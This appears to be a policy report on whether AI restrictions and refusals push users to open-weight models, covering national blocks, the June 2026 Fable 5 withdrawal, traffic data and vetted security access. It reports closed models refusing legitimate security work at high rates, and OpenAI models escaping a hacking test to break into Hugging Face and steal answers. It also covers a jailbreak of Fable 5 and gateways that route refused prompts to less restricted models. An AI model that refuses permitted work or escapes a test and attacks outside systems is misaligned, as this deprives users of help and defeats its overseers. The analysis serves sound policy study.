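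That would put *d*, the diversion share, at about 0.25 for DeepSeek, and lower still after subtracting the Russians who would have chosen DeepSeek anyway. But this estimate depends heavily on the comparison country. Armenia also has ChatGPT and has a similar income per person to Belarus, yet only 6.6% of working-age Armenians used AI, compared with 8.4% of Belarusians. Judging by Armenia, the restrictions did not reduce the number of AI users in Belarus.

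The number of people who switch can also jump when a better substitute appears. ChatGPT had been unavailable in China for more than two years when DeepSeek had its breakthrough in January 2025. Misra and colleagues found that AI use there rose from 8% to 20% of working-age people in the following months, though Microsoft's later half-yearly figure is 16.3%. Some of the newcomers may already have been using Chinese chatbots that Microsoft didn't count, but many had probably been waiting for something good and free.

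AI use has kept growing in the restricted countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia. It grew by 26% in Kazakhstan, which isn't restricted, so the restrictions don't seem to have held growth back much. Microsoft doesn't mention DeepSeek when discussing these increases, and people may have been turning to other products.

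### Getting round the block in Italy

People can also respond to a national block by disguising their location. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

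That number refers to the chance that a programmer published a release (a finished version of a program) on a given day. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and even their total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It looked at more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer reported problems. The often-quoted 50% is therefore a poor measure of what people lose when a government blocks a chatbot.

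Both versions of the study found that Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the expected level. About 9% more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides a user's location. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

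These figures don't measure how many Italians got back into ChatGPT. The ban also didn't affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, so programmers could switch to that. Hardly anyone would have moved to an open-weight model, because those available in April 2023 were much weaker than ChatGPT. Users cut off today would have far better open-weight models to choose from.

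### Scientists in blocked countries

Scientists in China seem to have bypassed OpenAI's block on a large scale. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. ChatGPT at the time overused certain words, such as "delve".

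By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where OpenAI offered the service. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot that was legal in China, opened to the general public only at the end of that month, so it can't explain the difference. The classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, but it wasn't consistently worse for the blocked countries.

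Chinese scientists may have more use for a tool that polishes English, so Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. They found no significant difference in use between blocked and unblocked countries over the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Over the whole period, use was about two percentage points higher in the blocked countries.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science, which goes a little further than the evidence. Demand may have been higher in China than in Japan or South Korea for reasons other than language, so the block could have reduced use in China without bringing it below the level in those countries. Polishing an abstract takes a few minutes, and one working account could serve a whole laboratory, so the block may have done more to discourage people who wanted to use ChatGPT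 all day. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting around the block, or more motivated to try, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge.

Intermediaries weren't hard to find. Some sold approved accounts and foreign phone numbers online, and others ran proxy servers that passed requests on to OpenAI.

A scientist in Beijing who reaches ChatGPT this way still gets OpenAI's refusals, and OpenAI still receives the requests. The restriction has failed, but it hasn't pushed the scientist to a less-safeguarded model. Monitoring is harder, though, because OpenAI no longer knows where the user is and may have the wrong name on the account. If OpenAI bans that account, the user can buy another.

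### American providers and Chinese developers

OpenAI continued to detect API requests from China despite its block, according to Bao and colleagues, and on 9 July 2024 it took further steps to stop them. Anthropic's September 2025 ban on majority Chinese-owned companies went further because it also covered their subsidiaries abroad.

These two measures mainly affected developers and companies, and there is much less evidence about where they went than about where ordinary users went. Microsoft's figures are of little help here because they track website visits, and developers' programs contact an API directly.

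Some Chinese developers kept using American models. Three laboratories distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts, and no substitute would have served them as well. A company that only needed a customer chatbot had much less reason to risk using fraudulent accounts when Chinese models were available.

The cut-offs may have helped those Chinese models by reducing competition in their home market, but Beijing's own restrictions on foreign chatbots had the same effect, and the two are hard to separate. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals also won a lot of business on OpenRouter from developers who could have used Claude, so their success doesn't depend only on customers American companies turned away.

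### What a cut-off can tell us about a refusal

Someone whose request Claude Fable 5 refuses can still use other closed models, but national restrictions often remove several of those at once. Google's Gemini, for example, was unavailable in China, Russia and Iran at the time of Bao and colleagues' study. Among ordinary users, DeepSeek's share in Russia or Belarus is therefore probably well above the share that would switch to open-weight models because of a few refusals. The US export-control order of June 2026 falls between a refusal and a national restriction, because it took Fable 5 away from everyone but left other closed models available.

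This reasoning is less reliable for people who want something that every careful provider refuses. A student in Belarus may choose DeepSeek because it is available, and would be just as happy with ChatGPT. A person who wants a working exploit may choose DeepSeek because it refuses less, and the other closed models may be no use to them. National usage figures can't distinguish between the two.

The evidence on VPNs doesn't apply to refusals either. A VPN hides the user's location, but a classifier blocks a request for its content, whatever country it comes from. To stay with the same provider, a refused user has to reword the request, find a jailbreak or pass a verification check, all of which may be harder than buying a VPN subscription. So some people who would get around a national block might switch to an open-weight model when refused.

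## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn for 18 days in June 2026?

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to Claude Fable 5, the company's best public model. Within days the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, and its traffic grew very fast. The traffic Anthropic lost was at most about half as large as that growth, much of which probably had nothing to do with Fable 5. Many commentators, however, connected the two events and described a rush to open models.

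### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other Claude models stayed available.

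The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, anyone who could use Kimi still had access to this ability after the order. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its comparison covers only what was in Amazon's report, not everything a jailbroken Fable 5 might do.

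On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. A new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to charge them separately for all Fable 5 use after 7 July. It pushed that date back to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and then to 19 July. From 20 July, its more expensive plans included Fable 5 as standard. Anyone who stayed away in July may therefore have done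 so because of the new limits rather than the 18-day interruption.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices also asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began a preview with around 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House later cleared a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July.

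Nobody lost a model they were already using, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But for a few days at the end of June, most customers could use neither company's newest model. The best closed models still on general sale were older ones such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### When did GLM-5.2 come out?

Sources give different release dates for GLM-5.2 because Z.ai released it in stages. Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). NVIDIA (2026) also lists 16 June as the date the weights appeared on Hugging Face. Subscribers therefore got the model one day after the American order, and everyone else got it four days after.

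The order probably influenced the timing of the launch but not the model itself. Z.ai's announcement, reproduced in *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, promised subscribers access "at this special moment", 5:21 that evening, the same clock time at which Anthropic had received the order.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where the traffic went. It uses daily data from OpenRouter to count prompt tokens, the text that customers send to a model.

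| Week in June | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | GLM | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable's launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

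The 0% figure for GLM is wrong. A daily table in the same analysis shows that customers sent an older model, GLM-5.1, about 63 billion tokens a day before the order, or between 1% and 2% of all traffic. GLM's later weekly shares match GLM-5.2's daily traffic almost exactly, so the weekly table probably leaves out GLM-5.1.

The totals may also be incomplete. In the first week, the shares of the eight developers in the weekly table add up to 99.8%, which leaves almost nothing for xAI and OpenRouter's many other suppliers. The table may cover only the most popular models.

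### How much of GLM's growth could have come from Anthropic?

The two GLM models together handled about 0.4 trillion tokens in the week of the order. By late June they handled about 330 billion a day, or 2.3 trillion a week, a gain of roughly 1.9 trillion a week. How much Anthropic lost depends on what would have happened to its traffic without the order.

| Way of measuring Anthropic's loss | Loss (trillion tokens a week) | Compared with GLM's gain |
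|---|---|---|
| Actual fall since the week of Fable's launch | 0.32 | About a sixth |
| Shortfall if it would have kept its 20.7% share | 1.0 | About half |
| Shortfall if it would have kept the 19.1% share it had before Fable | 0.5 | About a quarter |

The middle row is based on the assumption that Anthropic would have kept the extra share it gained in Fable's launch week while the whole market grew. That assumption is generous, because many people try a new model once and then return to their usual one. Compared with the week before Fable came out, Anthropic's traffic rose by about a trillion tokens.

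Even these fractions rest on the assumption that all the traffic Anthropic lost went to GLM. OpenAI's traffic grew by about 0.6 trillion tokens a week over the same period, nearly twice Anthropic's actual fall, so all of it could have gone to OpenAI, another closed provider. But these are net changes, so more work could have moved to GLM than the totals show.

GLM may have taken more share from other Chinese developers than from Anthropic. Between the week of the order and the end of June, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent together lost 8.5 percentage points, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The four Chinese developers' combined traffic also fell by at least half a trillion tokens. Including GLM, the Chinese developers' share fell from 67.6% to 65.8%. If the order had caused a large move from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones, that share should have risen.

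The daily figures also suggest that GLM's growth came from its new model. Fable 5 was gone by the night of 12 June, but use of GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter didn't surge until the following Tuesday. GLM-5.1 handled 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its usual 63 billion. On Tuesday, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, even GLM-5.1 rose to 231 billion. *Quantitative Analysis* does not establish whether developers were trying models by hand or their software was redirecting requests automatically.

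Part of the dip was a normal weekend lull, and some Fable 5 users may have switched to DeepSeek, for which there are no daily figures. Still, losing Fable 5 did not by itself make people switch to the GLM model that was already available.

### Why the withdrawal is a poor experiment

GLM-5.2 would have attracted developers even without the order, because it was cheap and performed well. It cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8 and $10 and $50 for Fable 5. In one set of tests, Fable 5 cost an average of $31 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $2.40. Willison noted that GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's general index and second to Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building websites.

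Fable's users could also switch easily to Opus 4.8, which was still available through the same account. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* quotes a software engineering test on which GLM-5.2 ranked one place behind Opus 4.8, and both were well behind Fable. Switching to GLM therefore didn't restore the performance Fable's users had lost. It saved them money, but they could have saved the same amount by switching while Fable was still available.

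They had also been using Fable for only three days. They took to it quickly, and within four days Fable received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 on a service run by the web hosting company Vercel, according to its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). But few companies can have built a product around Fable by then. A company that had relied on it for a year might have reacted much more strongly.

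GLM's low price and good timing make displacement look larger than it was, while Fable's brief availability and access to Opus 4.8 would make displacement smaller than in a longer or broader withdrawal. The June figures are therefore a weak guide to what would happen if the government withdrew every Claude model for six months.

### Other records from June

Vercel's AI Gateway, like OpenRouter, passes requests to many companies' models. GLM-5.2's daily traffic also grew rapidly there, rising about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, but 61% was about the same as its share in April. Vercel's data don't confirm OpenAI's gain on OpenRouter, because OpenAI's share of tokens on Vercel fell from 12.5% to 10.3%, though its share of spending rose. The June shares include the 12 days before the order.

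The share of American businesses paying for Anthropic's AI rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, according to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) by the payments company Ramp. Only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used services that offer many companies' models, which Ramp treats as a rough sign of open-weight use. Of those businesses, 93.2% also paid Anthropic.

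These numbers rule out a mass departure of American businesses, but not a partial shift of their work to other models, because a company that keeps its Claude subscription while sending half its work to GLM still counts as an Anthropic customer. Ramp's data also leave out foreign companies, which had the most reason to worry because the order was aimed at foreign users.

### Did Fable's users come back?

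Fable's daily traffic on Vercel returned almost exactly to its level before the order, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). In July, Fable made up 13.2% of all spending on the service, second only to Opus 4.8. But nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. Vercel takes this to mean the work returned with different customers.

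That finding doesn't prove that the early users left for good. Fable was available for only a few days in June, and Vercel compares those days with a whole month. If ten times as many teams tried Fable in July, nine in ten would be new even if every original team had come back. July's teams would then have to use it much less on average, since total daily traffic was the same. Vercel doesn't report the share of June's users who returned, which would be the most useful number.

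Many businesses showed little interest in Fable 5 even when they could get it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month back, the model accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that its share of spending had stalled at 11% two months after the launch. Ramp blames the price. Opus 4.8 cost half as much and was good enough for much of the same work, though Fable 5's new limits and stricter filters may also have contributed.

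Fable's strongest competitor for customers seems to have been another closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol, the best of the GPT-5.6 models, made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens in Ramp's July data, despite its delayed release. Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from Sol, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi K3, forced Anthropic to keep Fable in its subscriptions. In card spending recorded by Slash, another payments company, Anthropic regained the lead over OpenAI in July, so OpenAI had been ahead in June (*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, 2026). Some customers may have switched to OpenAI while Fable was unavailable, although Slash doesn't link OpenAI's lead to the withdrawal.

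Use of open-weight models continued to grow after Fable returned. On Vercel, their share of tokens rose from 29% in June to 36% in July, and their share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%. GLM-5.2 and the newly released Kimi K3 accounted for nearly all the extra spending. Some of this growth could be a delayed reaction to the order, since a company may need weeks to test a new model and move its work. But Google, whose models the government hadn't restricted, accounted for most of the spending share that the four largest American providers lost in July.

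### Reports of a surge

On 9 July, the news agency AFP reported that the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI were driving interest in open models, in a story Hürriyet Daily News ran as *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. The next day, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) cited the story as evidence of a trend among businesses.

AFP's main figure was that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of OpenRouter traffic had dropped from 55% to 33% between January and June. In the weekly data above, their combined share was already 33% in the week of 2–8 June, before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the order can't have caused that drop. The three companies lost about 3 more percentage points between the week of the order and the end of June. The decline continued after Fable returned, judging by Taboga's figure of 23% for late July, which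 also includes xAI.

AFP's remaining evidence came from interviews. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup and had relied heavily on Fable, called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. He did not say he had moved his work to an open model. Another analyst, Poe Zhao, told Reuters to expect "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some of their requests to GLM-5.2 while continuing to use other models.

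Partial routing could still make switching faster the next time a provider or government withdraws a model. A company that has already tested GLM-5.2 and connected it to its software can send it all requests within minutes, whereas most of Fable's users in June would have had to do that testing and setup first.

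## Do refusals drive legitimate professionals to open-weight models?

In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, was investigating an intruder in the company's systems. The closed models it tried first refused to help, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had come out a month earlier. This is the clearest public case of refusals pushing legitimate professionals to an open-weight model. Most of the other evidence consists of complaints, and nobody seems to have counted how many professionals have switched.

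### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's data-processing machines run hidden code. Over a weekend, the intruder collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped detect the break-in. The team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

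The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. But the log was full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder used to control compromised machines, and safeguards at the providers, which Hugging Face didn't name, blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days.

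Hugging Face said running the model itself had a second benefit, because the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company. It advised other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. But it wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had caused the intrusion when they escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

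### What did the refusal cost?

The refusals slowed the team down, but probably not by much. *The safety penalty*, from the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but neither it nor Hugging Face says by how long. The refusals came after the team had detected the break-in, so they can't have let the intruder in or delayed its detection.

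The quality of the analysis may also have suffered. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell harmless benchmark code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. A stronger model might have told them apart and saved some of that work. This is speculation, since nobody has published a comparison of how different models read the log.

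Switching to GLM-5.2 doesn't seem to have done any harm. Its weaker safeguards put nobody at risk here, because the team was investigating an attack on its own company. The closed providers could no longer monitor the requests, but monitoring them wouldn't have caught a criminal. The credentials were arguably safer than they would have been on another company's servers.

Other defenders could lose much more than Hugging Face did. Cisco Talos notes that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, while most organisations couldn't set one up during a crisis. Buying the processors alone can take months. A refusal is little more than a nuisance to defenders who can switch as easily as Hugging Face did, but it does the most damage to those who can't, either because they lack the hardware or because no open-weight model is good enough for the job.

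### What commentators made of it

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026), the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, presents the episode as a reversal of the usual story about open models. He writes that a closed model carried out the attack, guardrails kept other closed models from helping the defenders, and an open model helped them. Ng concludes that open-weight models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. He compares AI models to hammers, which help or harm depending mainly on how responsibly people use them.

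The first part of the story is a poor argument against safeguards. OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses on its public products to measure the models' full hacking ability. The attack therefore shows what a very capable model can do without its usual safeguards. The hammer comparison also fits badly, since OpenAI's staff had given the models a test to solve, and the models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Ng could reply that responsible staff would have built a more secure test environment.

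The rest of the story supports the narrower claim that defenders need a model that will read attack material. It can't show that open-weight models increase safety overall, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Ng also accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests and detailed directions for hurting people. He disagrees with Anthropic and OpenAI partly about how much legitimate work they should block to prevent misuse.

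Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused its requests. The Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models at the time, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

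Sherman is right that a ban would have taken away the model the team used. But American open-weight models such as gpt-oss also existed, and Hugging Face doesn't say whether it tried any of them. They might have done the job less well or refused some of it. The case shows the value of having a capable model that defenders can run privately, but it is weaker evidence that the model had to be Chinese.

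Investigators also have reasons besides refusals to use their own models. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia lists privacy, the cost of processing large amounts of data, and providers' limits on how many requests a customer can send. She teaches a SANS course on running models locally, so she has a stake in the subject, but she doesn't recommend using only local models. Some investigators who take her advice would presumably have moved to local models even if Claude and GPT had never refused their requests.

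### How often do closed models refuse security work?

The most direct measurement comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models there, all of them legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%. So a student who moved from Claude to Llama could expect about a third as many refusals.

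The models refused most often in some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% about analysing malware and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests to analyse logs, the task Hugging Face later needed help with from models about two years newer. The students' logs may have contained less attack code than Hugging Face's, and the newer models' filters are stricter, so the type of task is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse a particular request.

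Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. When students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. Students may have been more likely to mention authorisation when a request looked dangerous. But the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers reworded refused requests to leave those statements out, which suggests that the statements contributed to the refusals. Some refusals might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

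There is good reason to doubt a user's claim to be authorised, since the hacker in Addis Ababa also made that claim to Claude and GPT. Campbell and colleagues argue that models should take account of authorisation, but a typed sentence can't prove it, so the provider has to check who the user is in some other way.

The models in this study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. Recent closed models can be much stricter. In the November 2026 test described earlier, the strictest refused up to 62% of the safe requests. These results cover only security, and no comparable measurement seems to exist for medicine or biology, even though Fable 5's filters also covered biology.

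Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, blame policies that ban whole topics or sort requests by how attack-related they look. They propose that providers judge the technical content of each request, weighing how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex that attack is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. A request to explain a past attack might pass such a test, but an attacker who sent the same request would get the same answer.

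### Have many professionals moved?

Security staff complained about Fable 5 within days of its launch. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, security specialist Matt Suiche said the model treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and downgraded the user. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July, Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread Willison's article about the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had already acknowledged the over-refusal. Fable rerouted such requests to Opus 4.8, so these users didn't have to leave Anthropic.

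InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the dispute, reports that some security teams turn to open-weight models on their own machines after a hosted service repeatedly refuses them. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said the policy was pushing law-abiding specialists to Chinese open models, particularly the GLM family.

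The same account includes a company with a different motive. Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, said his colleagues mostly use hosted frontier models for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but look for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems to keep the material under their control. An unpublished vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so such a company has reason to keep it off Anthropic's servers even if Claude never refuses.

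Companies can also automate the switch. Cisco Talos suggests a gateway that detects when a hosted model refuses a prompt and sends it to a less restricted model that the company controls. If a company installed one, the diversion share *d* for refused requests would be close to 1, without any employee deciding to leave Claude.

None of these sources gives the number of teams that have switched models, and it may still be small. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports research by the security company Flashpoint that found only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. The other 75% have no installed system for a refusal to disrupt, though individual analysts may sometimes use a chatbot. There seems to be no published survey on whether security staff have changed models because of refusals.

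### Vetted access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI offer to relax their safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work they have checked. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary model declines but may offer defensive help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

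OpenAI now runs this programme as Daybreak Trusted Access, which has two levels. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026. The table combines the current terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and from OpenAI. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
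|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |
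| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations, governments and individuals | None published |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing, vulnerability research | Organisations | None published |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their registration details and confirm they use certain security controls. For Red Team Access, they need evidence that they do red teaming, such as a recognised accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government.

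The programmes leave out quite a few legitimate users. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's more permissive levels. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for users with Daybreak Red, so these researchers don't benefit. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model in its lowest level. However, it generally requires data retention, with some exceptions, which is a problem for anyone with confidential material.

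Security firms that work for clients, such as the specialists many companies hire after a break-in, face an extra step. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to use Claude on a client's systems has to apply again, which takes about another week. OpenAI prohibits extending Daybreak to customers and refers such firms to a separate partner programme. In an earlier version of its terms, from October, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

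Approved users still get refusals. InternetUA reports that people in the industry complain of models behaving inconsistently even after verification. The same request can get a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal on different days. Anthropic warns approved customers that its filters may still block work that their access level allows.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026), a security and AI researcher, argues for largely ending this kind of gatekeeping. He wants companies to make frontier hacking abilities widely available in closed models while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a service that monitors them. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious activity are a reason to doubt the last point. But his proposal would keep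 far more defenders on monitored services than a programme that requires each of them to apply.

### Would vetted access have kept Hugging Face's team?

OpenAI and Anthropic both already had their programmes at the time of the intrusion. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only afterwards, and Hugging Face hasn't said whether it had applied to Anthropic's.

Applying during the incident would have been too slow. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the company was then aiming to decide within two business days. Hugging Face published its account on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. An application made on Monday might have brought a decision on Wednesday, while GLM-5.2 finished the analysis in hours. OpenAI gave no target, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned applicants in June that approval wasn't automatic.

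Advance approval could well have kept the Hugging Face team on a closed model. The team tried closed models first and left only when those models refused, so it was evidently willing to send its logs to another company. OpenAI's programme already covered malware analysis. But filters might still have stopped some of the work. In a September approval letter, which Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic says that verification doesn't unlock command-and-control infrastructure, the systems an attacker uses to direct hacked machines. Hugging Face only wanted to *analyse* traces of such a system, but a filter could have mistaken that for building one.

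Hugging Face may also be harder to keep than most customers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has built the business on open models and spoken out against restricting them. Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. A bank's security team with no commitment to open models and no servers ready to run GLM-5.2 would have more reason to apply for verification and stay with Claude.

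Lee doesn't think verification is enough, even for a verified team. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote. He co-wrote a post-mortem that recommends testing an open-weight model in advance, and admits his bias towards it. The June withdrawal supports him on this point. When the government's order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, the members of Project Glasswing lost access too, even though Anthropic had already vetted them.

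## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Hugging Face's investigators could do without closed models in July because GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was good enough to read their log. An attacker whom Claude refuses can likewise switch to an open-weight model if one can do the job, but otherwise has to find another method. Much of the dispute about displacement therefore depends on the capability gap, which is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Most measurements from 2026 put the gap between three and eight months, depending on the test.

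### What the gap does to displacement

The gap affects *a* in the displacement formula, *d* × *a* / (1 − *m*), where *a* is the harm that a displaced attempt does relative to the same attempt on the restricted model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of blocked attackers switch and that monitoring would have stopped 30% of attempts on the original service. If *a* is one fifth, the restriction cuts total harm by about 77%. If *a* is three fifths, the cut is about 31%. At seven eighths, total harm is unchanged, and if the open-weight model is an equally good substitute, the restriction raises harm by about 14%. A restriction that reduces harm when a company imposes it can therefore stop doing so a few months later if open-weight models catch up.

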